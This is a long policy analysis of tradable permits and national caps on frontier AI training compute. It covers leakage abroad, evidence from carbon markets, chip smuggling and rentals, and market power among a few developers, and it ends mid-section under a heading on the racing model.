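Trump's approach is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. It asks companies to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the process (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). It sets no speed limit, and nobody can enforce it in court. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups had asked the Senate for binding government standards, because companies decide how much to disclose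 when transparency is voluntary.

One signatory, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has since asked for legal limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but wants legislation to slow AI development. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. This wait is a shorter version of the age limit. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, with regulators blocking a model that passed a threshold unless safety had improved to match. The essay does not specify the thresholds. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports Casar's reply that slowing down was not enough and that Congress had to ban AI too powerful to control.

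### The reply from supporters of permits

Supporters of permits can reply first that equal limits waste money. In the earlier example, it cost $450 million to make Alder, Birch and Cedar each cut 10 units, compared with $270 million when they could trade.

Uniform shares can be especially hard on unusual companies. A laboratory that does only research has no customers, so a rule that reserved 70% of compute for customers would leave it unable to use most of its chips, or force it to start selling a product. A company that already served millions of people could meet the same rule much more easily. Under a permit system, the research laboratory could buy permits for the compute it needed, and the regulator would not have to write an exception for it.

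Fist, Khan and colleagues do not propose permits in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, but they also worry about cost. They want any slowdown to target only work that could do serious and irreversible harm, and to avoid putting cautious laboratories at a disadvantage. If automated AI research passed a danger threshold, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safety or to wider use of existing models. A permit price could be one such incentive. But they are not sure that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the harm from badly designed rules.

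The flexibility of tradable permits is less valuable near a limit that nobody should exceed, but a government can set that limit and still allow trading below it, as the countries in *AI 2040* do.

The example of the three developers shows what such a ceiling might cost. With free trade under the cap of 90 units, Cedar used 37 units, Birch 31 and Alder 22. If the regulator lets them trade but limits each to 35 units, Cedar must cut 5 units instead of 3, and the other two cut 2 fewer between them. The total cost rises from $270 million to about $283 million, so the developers keep 93% of the savings from trading. If the ceiling is 32, the cost is $354 million and they keep just over half. At 30, nobody can buy permits, and the cost returns to $450 million.

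## The case that a national cap moves AI development abroad

The cost comparisons so far leave out what happens abroad. If only one country caps training, its developers can move work elsewhere, and foreign rivals can expand without permits. Sceptics expect both to happen and fear that the work will end up with developers who take less care. The objection applies equally to a national tax or to non-tradable limits.

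### How training could leave the country

A developer will train abroad if the extra cost is lower than the price of a permit. That cost includes finding chips and power in another country, moving the data there and protecting the finished model from theft.

Permit trading can reduce the temptation to train abroad. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar can each train abroad for an extra $25 million a unit. If each has to cut 10 units at home and cannot trade, Cedar's last unit of cutting would cost $60 million, so it cuts only about 4 units and moves the other 6 abroad. If they can trade, a permit costs $18 million, which is less than the extra cost of training abroad, so none of them moves any units. But if training abroad costs only an extra $12 million a unit, nobody will pay more than that for a permit. The three developers then cut 20 units in total and move 10 abroad, compared with 12 moved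 under equal limits without trading.

AI development can also move abroad without any company relocating. If the cap makes domestic models more expensive or delays new ones, customers may switch to foreign models, and foreign developers can spend the extra revenue on training.

A national cap could also move AI development abroad by making chips cheaper. A carbon cap reduces demand for coal and oil, which lowers their price for everyone outside the cap. Likewise, if capped developers bought fewer chips, foreign developers could buy more at a lower price. But a permit scheme that covers only training may not reduce demand for chips much, because companies can use their spare chips to run models for customers.

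Researchers may leave too, since many want to work on the largest models. They would take their knowledge of training methods with them, and their new employers would get more capability from each unit of compute. A leakage rate measured in compute would not include this gain.

### When leakage cancels the benefit

If a cap removes *H* units of training at home and adds *F* units abroad, the leakage rate is F/H. If each unit carries a risk of *h* at home and *f* abroad, then:

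change in total risk = (F × f) − (H × h)

The cap stops reducing total risk once the leakage rate, the share of the removed development that moves abroad, reaches h/f, where h and f are the risk per unit of development at home and abroad. Suppose a cap removes 30 units at home, the leakage rate is 20%, and foreign development is five times as risky per unit. The 6 units added abroad carry as much risk as the 30 removed at home, so total risk doesn't change. If foreign development were only twice as risky, the cap would reduce total risk as long as leakage stayed below 50%.

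Nobody has measured this ratio for AI. Weak safeguards or poor security would make foreign training riskier, but a developer far behind the frontier may add little danger with one more unit because it is building something others already have.

### What carbon models predict

No country has capped training, so estimates of leakage have to come from carbon markets. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 25 modelling studies and found an average leakage rate of 27%, with estimates ranging from −8% to 90%. A negative rate means the cap also reduced emissions elsewhere, for example by spreading cleaner technology.

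An earlier review, *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014), found less leakage. Its 310 estimates from 25 studies averaged 14%, and most were between 5% and 25%. The choice of model explains some of the difference. Chen and colleagues included more studies of single industries, and models that follow prices and incomes through the whole economy gave leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower.

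If 27% of the AI training that a cap cut at home moved abroad, the cap would increase total risk once foreign training was more than 3.7 times as risky per unit as domestic training. If 14% moved, foreign training would have to be about seven times as risky.

The models also predict less leakage when a cap covers more of the world's emissions. Chen and colleagues found that each additional 10% of global emissions under a cap lowered the estimated leakage rate by 4.7 percentage points. The 38 carbon markets operating in 2025 covered about 23% of global emissions. An American cap on AI would start with a much larger share of its target. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

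But harmful leakage is possible even with this concentration. If each country's share of the world's training matches its share of the world's compute, an American cap that removes a quarter of American training would remove 18% of the world total. For 20% of that to leak abroad, other countries would need to increase their training by only about 13%. They might do this by switching some of their existing chips from serving customers to training.

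### What happened under real carbon caps

The European Union has run a carbon market since 2005. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, compared French manufacturers in the market with similar ones outside it, using official data on the fuel each plant burned. The market led firms to cut emissions by 14% in its first phase (2005–2007) and by 16% in its second (2008–2012).

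The researchers then looked for signs that the firms had moved the pollution elsewhere. Firms did not import more materials, import materials that took more carbon to make, or buy more electricity instead of burning fuel. Output and employment did not fall either. The firms had mostly invested in cleaner equipment.

*Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) tested whether companies moved emissions between their own operations in different regions, using data on 1,122 companies, 261 of them in the European carbon market. It found no shift out of Europe, even among energy-intensive companies, and no shift from Europe to countries with weak climate policies.

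Both results come from years when complying was cheap. Manufacturers received most of their permits free, and the permit price fell from over €30 to almost nothing by the end of 2007. For most of the second phase, it was between €8 and €15. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues conclude only that modest differences in carbon prices do not cause leakage. A cap strict enough to slow frontier AI might create a much larger difference in costs between countries.

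The sceptics have better evidence from the American power market. Some north-eastern states cap carbon from power plants under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, but utilities there can import electricity from neighbouring states. Fell and Maniloff used data on generation and transmission in *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (2018), and found that coal-fired generation fell inside the scheme while gas-fired generation rose in surrounding states.

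An earlier version of the study estimated that about a quarter of the apparent reduction had leaked. But the neighbours' plants were cleaner, so the shift reduced total emissions by a further 1%. In the formula, this corresponds to a unit abroad carrying less risk than a unit at home, whereas sceptics of an AI cap expect it to carry more.

Chen and colleagues also pooled the most reliable studies of what happened under real caps. The table summarises their results alongside the closest equivalent in AI.

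| Where leakage might appear | Studies pooled | Result | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | No clear effect | Customers switch to foreign models |
| Electricity trade between American states | 4 | Small rise in coal power outside the cap, larger but uncertain rise in other power | Developers rent compute abroad |
| Transfers within companies | 4 | No clear effect overall, though Chinese firms moved emissions to sister companies | Developers use their own foreign data centres |
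| Investment | 4 | Clear shift to places without a cap | Companies build new data centres abroad |

The most worrying result for AI is that firms shifted investment away from China's pilot carbon markets. Permits there cost only about $5 a ton, so a low permit price does not guarantee that companies will stay. The result rests partly on counts of new subsidiaries, which do not show how much pollution moved. New investment changes the location of the cement industry slowly because a plant can run for decades. AI companies replace their chips every few years and are still adding capacity, so if they started building abroad, much of their computing could be there within a few years.

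### Why the models and the data disagree

Economic models usually predict more carbon leakage through trade than researchers have observed. Part of the reason is that governments issued too many permits in real carbon markets, and many companies could pass the cost on to customers. Energy was also only a small part of what most manufacturers spent.

The observed figures may also be too low, because comparing firms inside and outside a market cannot detect an effect common to both. For example, if a cap lowers coal prices worldwide, emissions may rise in countries that the researchers never examined. Modelers can include such effects, but many assume that companies cannot move their capital, so their estimates omit the investment leakage that researchers have observed.

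Compute probably resembles electricity more than steel or cement. A developer can use a distant data centre over a cable, and customers rarely care where a company trained its model. Model predictions of leakage also match the data best for electricity. In one model, leakage from California's carbon market was 45%. But power companies outside a cap can usually burn more gas at short notice, while AI developers can expand only if they can get advanced chips.

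### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. These controls show how hard it is to stop chips from reaching foreign developers. But they limit foreign supply rather than domestic training, so they do not show how much training a national cap would move abroad.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

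Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips combines two methods. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say left legal supply chains. Epoch AI reduced this number because some allegations might be false, then increased it on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each handles, which gave about 700,000. The assumption about undetected smuggling matters most, and the evidence for it is largely about tax evasion and corporate fraud.

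Other estimates of how many restricted chips have reached China also vary. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. At the high end, the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks China has received restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. That could mean 1.5 million chips or more, but Tom's Hardware had to guess how SemiAnalysis converted chips into power.

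Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In the largest criminal case, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, and that at least $510 million worth reached China.

Tighter controls seem to have encouraged smuggling. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is three times its estimate for 2024, partly because the United States restricted another chip in April 2025 and partly because smugglers switched to more powerful models. The controls have still held back most of the supply. If smuggled chips are about 3% of the world's compute, smuggling would weaken a cap that relied on similar controls but wouldn't defeat it.

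### Legal routes to foreign compute

Renting chips may be a bigger gap in export controls than smuggling them. American export rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips in third countries, with restrictions on certain customers and uses, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes these rentals. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025, of which about 9 million are available to rent. Those 9 million are more than four times the total compute that Epoch AI's figures imply for China. Most of them presumably serve other customers, but a Chinese developer that could not train at home would have many suppliers to approach.

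The United States has also relaxed its own export controls. In January 2026 it began considering applications to sell China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the new rule could allow sales of up to one million chips. The H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as the H100, so these sales could exceed Epoch AI's central estimate of all smuggling. A government that capped training at home while approving such sales would make it easier for training to move abroad.

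According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, Beijing is trying to help Huawei and other domestic manufacturers by discouraging purchases of American chips, although it made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Huawei cannot yet make enough chips to replace American ones. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

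Where training moves matters as well as how much of it moves. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access to AI pushes activity from places where auditors can see at least part of it to places where they can see very little. The argument concerns models that anyone can download, and some of the evidence is about using AI instead of building it. For example, 69% of organisations in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. This is little evidence of where developers would train models, but the concern about oversight still applies. If a developer moved a training run from Virginia to an unregulated data centre and kept it the same size, leaked compute would rise only by the size of that run, but there might be no regulator able to see it.

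### How a slowdown at home could slow foreign rivals

Foreign developers learn a great deal from American companies. They use published algorithms, train on the outputs of American models and may steal the models themselves. If American developers slowed down, their rivals would have less to copy. The sceptics leave this out when they assume that a cap would affect foreign progress only by moving activity abroad.

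The AI Futures Project estimates that China's raw capabilities are about four to eight months behind America's, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress halted. On these figures, China would progress between a third and two-thirds more slowly without American models and methods to copy.

Weak security strengthens this argument. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so China could steal a model built at full speed soon after it was finished. The group suggests that slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead by the time AI surpasses humans. Under a permit scheme, the United States could speed up again by issuing more permits if China seemed about to take the lead.

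*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) makes a related case against giving up safety rules to win a race. The performance gap between leading American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, which suggests that a lead gained by dropping safeguards will not last long. These figures are from early 2025, but the rapid spread of capabilities supports the idea that an American slowdown would affect other countries too.

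A cap's effect on existing foreign developers can matter more than leakage. In the earlier example, a 30-unit cut and 20% leakage left total risk unchanged. Suppose foreign developers were already using 40 units, each five times as risky as a unit at home, for a total of 200 units of risk. The 6 leaked units would raise foreign risk to 230. If foreign developers had less to copy, and this made each foreign unit 10% less risky, foreign risk would rise only to 207. Risk at home would still fall by 30, so the cap would lower total risk by 23 units.

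### Objections to the reverse case

In the same calculation, if the cap somehow made each foreign unit 10% riskier, foreign risk would rise to 253 units and the world would be worse off by 23 units.

A national cap could move AI development abroad by encouraging better algorithms. In carbon markets, a cleaner process invented under a cap can also reduce emissions elsewhere, an effect called negative leakage. In AI, the spread of new methods could instead be harmful, because the methods a cap encourages would get more capability from each unit of compute. Unless developers kept these methods secret, uncapped developers abroad could use them to train more powerful models.

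Under a cap of 90 units, the three developers would still train new models and sell access to them, so rivals could keep copying their outputs. Rivals would have less to copy than before, but the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year assumes that American progress stops completely, which this cap would not require. The estimate is also based on judgement rather than measurement.

The effect also weakens over time. Once foreign developers caught up, American restraint would no longer deprive them of anything. They would have to make their own advances, and might build up research teams and chip factories that they would otherwise have done without. A short slowdown timed to cover a dangerous period is therefore more likely to help than a permanent national cap.

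Supporters of domestic limits also hope that other countries will adopt similar ones. China might do so because it has its own reasons to want AI to be safe. If it did, the cap would reduce the capped activity abroad as well, a form of negative leakage that carbon models rarely include. A government could not count on this when setting the cap.

### Keeping companies at home with free permits

Carbon markets have usually tried to prevent leakage by giving permits away. But free permits don't make a company more likely to stay if it can keep them wherever it trains, because it could sell them and train abroad. They work better if a company loses them when it leaves. In the example, each developer's 30 free permits are worth $540 million, which would then give it a strong reason not to close its domestic operations.

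However, an AI company can rent foreign chips for its largest training run without closing its offices or losing its free permits. A regulator could discourage this by tying free permits to how much training a company does at home, but that would also weaken the incentive to cut training, as in Bornstein and Bedi's scheme. In the carbon models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, subsidies tied to output lowered leakage by about 6.5 percentage points, though this result could be due to chance.

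A national cap would be more effective if companies had to surrender permits for all their training, wherever they do it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American companies, own about 71% of the world's AI compute. If the rule also covered training by their cloud customers, developers would have far fewer places to train without permits.

Cloud companies would then have to know who their customers were and what those customers were doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* already recommends such checks, because without them the American government cannot tell how Chinese companies use rented chips. Strict rules might drive some customers to foreign providers. Gomes suggests combining monitoring with subsidised access, which would give foreign developers a reason to stay where auditors can see them. But a subsidy for training would work against the cap unless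 those developers also needed permits.

### Charges and rules at the border

A border charge makes importers pay roughly what domestic producers pay under the cap. The European Union has applied one to steel, cement, aluminium and several other goods since January 2026. That charge is too recent to have produced good evidence on leakage, so estimates still come from models. Branger and Quirion found that border charges reduce the leakage rate by 6 percentage points, and Chen and colleagues found a reduction of about 8.

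*The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compared several economic models and found that border carbon charges do little to reduce the overall cost of cutting emissions and mainly shift more of it to countries without a cap. This could persuade those countries to cooperate, or it could start a trade war.

A border charge on AI could also miss most of a model's training. Each ton of steel has its own emissions, but a developer trains a model once and can then serve any number of customers. If the charge were proportional to sales in the capped country, a developer with few customers there would pay for only a small part of the training.

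A market-access rule would require permits for the whole training run before anyone could sell the model in the country. This would remove most of the reason for American developers to train abroad, since they need American customers. The rule would restrain China less, because China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they cannot have large American sales to lose. A military laboratory may have no sales at all, and a developer that lets people download its model for free makes no sale that border officials could tax or stop.

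Border rules protect domestic companies from unfair competition better than they prevent dangerous training. That protection may be enough if leakage consists mainly of commercial developers moving abroad to avoid permits, but the rules do little if the main danger is a foreign government building a powerful model for its own use.

### Capping chip production

A cap on chip production would prevent leakage through cheaper chips, because the chips that domestic developers gave up would never be made. It would also affect foreign developers that no domestic training rule could cover.

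This remedy is unusually strong for now because Huawei produces so little compute. Suppose Nvidia produces 100 units a year and Huawei produces 4. If the cap cut Nvidia's production to 75 and Huawei doubled its own, Huawei would replace only 4 of the missing 25 units, a leakage rate of 16%. Doubling would be difficult, because Huawei already has strong reasons to expand and lacks advanced memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot obtain memory from abroad.

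Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, so the cap would need cooperation from other governments or pressure on their companies. Over time, it would also encourage China and other countries to build chip factories outside the cap. It would work best in the first few years, before those factories could open.

### Linking national schemes

Extending the cap to more countries deals with leakage most directly. RFF's *The Prospects for Pennsylvania as a RGGI Member* modelled the state joining the north-eastern carbon market and found that emissions fell both in Pennsylvania and nationally, with little effect on the state's electricity prices.

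Which countries join a cap matters as much as how many join. In one model reviewed by Chen and colleagues, leakage from European climate policy through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% if China took part. An American AI cap linked only to those of close allies would make it harder for American companies to relocate, but Chinese developers would remain outside it. A cap covering just the United States and China would include about 82% of the AI compute installed since 2022.

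China would have little reason to accept permits based on its present share of compute, which American export controls have kept low. The United States would be equally reluctant to pay for Chinese permits if China received a larger allocation. Each government would also need to check the other's training, which is harder than checking a domestic company's. But the AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could delay AI development by years or even decades, while American limits alone might delay it by a year or so.

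## Whether developers' costs differ enough, and whether so few can trade

Trading makes a cap cheaper, whether it covers one country or several, only if some developers can cut training at lower cost than others and will sell their spare permits. The 40% saving in the example of Alder, Birch and Cedar depended on their assumed costs, and real developers' costs may differ less. There are also so few developers that a large one could move the permit price, or buy permits just to hold back its rivals.

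### How the saving depends on cost differences

In the example, cutting *q* units cost ½ × c × q², so *c* was the slope of a developer's marginal cost. Now suppose *n* developers start with the same amount of compute and have to cut *Q* units between them. If each cuts Q/n units:

cost of equal cuts = Q²/(2n) × arithmetic mean of the slopes

If they can trade, each cuts p/c units. These cuts have to add up to *Q*, which determines the price, and the total becomes:

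cost with trade = Q²/(2n) × harmonic mean of the slopes

The harmonic mean is *n* divided by the sum of 1/c across developers. Dividing one cost by the other gives:

cost with trade ÷ cost of equal cuts = harmonic mean ÷ arithmetic mean

The arithmetic and harmonic means are equal if every developer has the same slope, and otherwise the harmonic mean is lower. The slopes in the table have an arithmetic mean of 3.

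| Slopes of the three developers | Harmonic mean | Saving from trade |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | None |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2.77 | 8% |
| 1, 2, 6 | 1.8 | 40% |
| 1, 1, 7 | 1.4 | 53% |

Even when one developer's costs rise twice as fast as another's, trading may save only 8%.

Developers that start with different amounts of compute can also gain from trade, but how much depends on the rule that trading replaces. Suppose three developers all have a slope of 1 and use 50, 40 and 30 units. If a regulator limits each to 30 units, they cut 20, 10 and 0 units, at a total cost of $250 million. With trade, each would cut 10 units and the total would be $150 million. If the regulator instead told each developer to cut its use by a quarter, the total would be about $156 million, and trading would save only 4%. A well-chosen quota can therefore achieve most of this kind of gain without a market.

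Newell and Stavins (2000), in *Cost Heterogeneity and the Potential Savings from Market-Based Policies*, combined both kinds of difference in a rule of thumb for the saving compared with equal percentage cuts:

saving ≈ 1 − 1/(1 + α + β)

Here α measures how much firms differ in their starting emissions per unit of output, and β measures how much they differ in their response to a price (1/c in the example). Each is a variance divided by the square of the mean. For nitrogen oxides from power plants in the eastern United States, α was about 0.1 and β about 0.7, which implies a saving of 44%. The formula is approximate, and for slopes of 1, 2 and 6 it gives 28% instead of the exact 40%.

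Estimates for pollution vary too much to show what to expect in AI. In *Estimating the Gains to Emission Trading*, Newell, Pizer and Shih (2004) note that engineering studies had predicted savings from trading of 7% to 95%. Newell and his colleagues instead used the costs that American steel plants reported between 1979 and 1985. Their preliminary result was that trading in sulphur dioxide would have saved 5–14% of the plants' spending on controlling all air pollution, and a larger share of their spending on controlling sulphur dioxide alone.

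### What it costs a developer to train less

A developer that trains less loses future revenue, because its next model arrives later or is less capable, but it can use the freed chips to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic earned $4.5 billion in 2025 from about $2.7 billion of compute for customers, or $1.67 per dollar of that compute. According to Gan, Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. So it could probably recover part of the cost of training less immediately. A laboratory with few customers would have to rent out its spare chips instead.

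| Developer and period | Compute for R&D | Compute for customers | R&D share of the two | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | $53 million |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | $27 million |

The figures for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, come from documents they published when they listed their shares. The Anthropic figures come from press reports and are less certain.

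These companies are in different positions, but the table gives averages, and a permit market depends on the value of the last project each developer would drop. Z.ai's heavy spending on research could mean that it has many speculative projects it can drop with little loss, or that its future depends on every one of them.

The way developers use compute also changes quickly. OpenAI put about three-quarters of its compute spending into R&D in 2024 and about half in 2025. At Anthropic, at least 62% of compute spending went on something other than serving paying customers in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's compute spending is also growing faster, fourfold a year compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If a regulator based permits on past use, Anthropic would soon be shorter of permits than OpenAI. Trading may be more useful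 for correcting out-of-date allocations than for exploiting lasting differences in cost.

Delay becomes more expensive as the cuts get deeper. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. If a laboratory halves the share of its compute that goes to capability research, from 50% to 25%, the period lasts about 22 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because the laboratory keeps adding chips. To extend the period by a full year, it would have to cut the share to about 8%.

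If permits carry risk weights, a developer can also cut risk by using more compute for safety, choosing a safer but less efficient training method, or paying for more evaluations. Epoch AI's breakdown does not separate any of these from other spending. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, but that figure does not measure how much progress the company would give up by doing so.

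Nobody has a reliable estimate of how steeply any developer's abatement costs rise, so a forecast that trading would save 8% is as defensible as a forecast that it would save 40%.

### Who would buy and sell

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
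|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

A market of only these five would be about as concentrated as one with four or five equally sized traders. Their shares of training compute could differ, because the estimates also include compute used to serve customers.

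The five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Including smaller developers would add traders, but the scheme would then regulate a lot of training that poses little danger. Requiring data-centre owners to surrender the permits instead would not solve the shortage of traders. Epoch AI found that five companies own 71% of AI compute, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

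### How a large trader can move the price

Hahn (1982), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, showed how a single large firm could profit from manipulating a permit market by trading fewer permits than it would if it took the price as given.

Suppose Alder has this power. If it sells 5 permits instead of 8, the price rises from $18 million to $22.5 million. Alder also has to cut less, and its final cost falls from $18 million to zero. Cedar's rises from $153 million to $183 million. But the total cost of the cuts rises only from $270 million to $281 million, so trading still saves 94% as much as before.

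The free allocation now affects how much each developer cuts, so the independence property no longer holds. If Alder received 10 permits and the others 40 each, Alder would be a buyer and would buy fewer permits to keep the price down. The price would be $11.25 million, half the price when Alder was a seller, although the cap and everyone's costs were the same.

Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, explains that the problem disappears in Hahn's model if the large firm receives exactly as many permits as it would use in a competitive market, which for Alder is 22. But to calculate this number, the regulator would need to know everyone's costs, which a permit market is supposed to make unnecessary.

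In the sulphur market, four firms received 43% of the allowances for 1995–99, yet the studies Montero reviews found no sign of manipulation. The four were heavy buyers from 2000 onwards, but some also sold large numbers of allowances, which a buyer trying to hold down the price would not do. But nobody had formally compared prices with marginal costs. Many of those utilities were also local monopolies, whereas frontier developers compete for the same customers.

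### Buying permits to hold back rivals

Competition for customers gives a developer a reason to buy permits it does not need. Misiolek and Elder pointed out in 1989 that a large firm could use a permit market to raise its rivals' costs.

Suppose Cedar buys 10 extra permits and leaves them unused. The price rises to $24 million, and the others train less. Alder's compute falls from 22 units to 16, and Birch's from 31 to 28. The plan costs Cedar an extra $279 million, part of which goes to the rivals it wants to hold back, because they sell it permits they received free. Cedar still gains if a bigger lead is worth more than $279 million to it. Frontier developers already spend far more than that to get ahead. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

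Cedar's unused permits reduce total training from 90 units to 80, so hoarding does not weaken the cap. But it harms competition and the customers who would have used the rivals' models.

Montero doubts that regulators could recognise this motive from trading records. In one of his examples, the large firm has power over both the permit market and the product market, yet trades exactly as many permits as it would with power over the permit market alone. In California, electricity generators seem to have paid high prices for nitrogen oxide permits to justify charging more for power. Montero thinks that case is peculiar to California, but it shows that firms can exploit a permit market in ways its designers did not expect.

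### When hardly anyone trades

Some permit markets have failed because almost nobody traded in them. Wisconsin's Fox River had a market in water-pollution rights in the early 1980s. The potential savings looked large, but Montero cites only one recorded trade, between a municipal sewage plant and a paper mill.

Theory does not predict such a complete failure. In a model by Malueg and Yates with only large traders, buyers understate what permits are worth to them and sellers overstate it. They trade less than they should, but still a significant amount, and the problem shrinks as more traders join. Montero is not fully satisfied with this model because it restricts the bids firms can make. With more freedom, firms could probably settle on many different outcomes.

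Frontier developers already sell one another compute, but they might refuse to sell permits to rivals. SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips from cloud companies, some of which build competing models. A developer that is refused chips can usually rent them from another supplier. If the number of permits were fixed and only four or five companies held them, a refusal could stop a rival's project, so holders would have more reason to refuse.

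### Why the highest bidder may not have the best use

Even when permits trade often, they can go to developers other than those whose use of them would benefit society most. A developer will pay more for a permit that helps it take customers from a rival, but the rival loses what the developer gains by taking them, so society gains nothing from the transfer.

Suppose only a third of Cedar's marginal cost is a real loss to society, such as services that its customers go without, and the rest is business that goes to Alder and Birch. Cedar would bid as before, and trading would lead to the same cuts of 18, 9 and 3 units. But those cuts would cost society $252 million, compared with $250 million for equal cuts, so the apparent saving of $180 million would disappear.

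Gan's racing model suggests that most of a laboratory's bid could be of this kind. In the model, three identical laboratories each choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out the value of all three. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value. A laboratory that finishes a year before a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5.

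Finishing a month earlier raises a laboratory's expected value by 2.75%. Receiving the money sooner accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, and better odds of winning the prize account for the other 2.5. The other two laboratories' odds fall by the same amount, so about nine-tenths of the gain is transferred from them.

Each laboratory weighs this gain against the danger, which Gan measures by cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A laboratory will accept another month of delay only if the same delay by all three would reduce *H* by at least:

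N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

*N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is how strongly the odds depend on finishing early (0.075 a month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three laboratories, the hurdle is 0.0825. Of that, 0.0075 comes from impatience combined with each laboratory counting only its own third of the hazard, and the rest comes from the contest.

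At the racing pace, a month's delay would reduce *H* by about 0.083, lowering the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%, so the laboratories have no reason to slow down further. If a rule set the same research share for all three, they would gain from a delay if each month reduced *H* by more than 0.0025.

| How the laboratories decide | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
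| Each races for the prize | 18 months | 75% |
| Each decides alone, but speed does not affect the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule maximises their joint value | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |

Voluntary restraint reduces the risk much less. If one laboratory adopts the pace of the 69-month rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also has a limited effect. When every laboratory has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, they put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54%.

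Gan does not model permits, but Gan's laboratories are identical, so trading permits would save them nothing. They slow down because of a limit that applies to all of them, and a fixed quota would provide that limit as well as a permit market would.

A permit market works better with more participants, but a government that encouraged new frontier developers for that reason might make the race worse. In the model, two laboratories would put 11% of their compute into capability research and face a 53% risk of catastrophe, while four would put in 95% and face an 81% risk.

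### How far to trust the racing model

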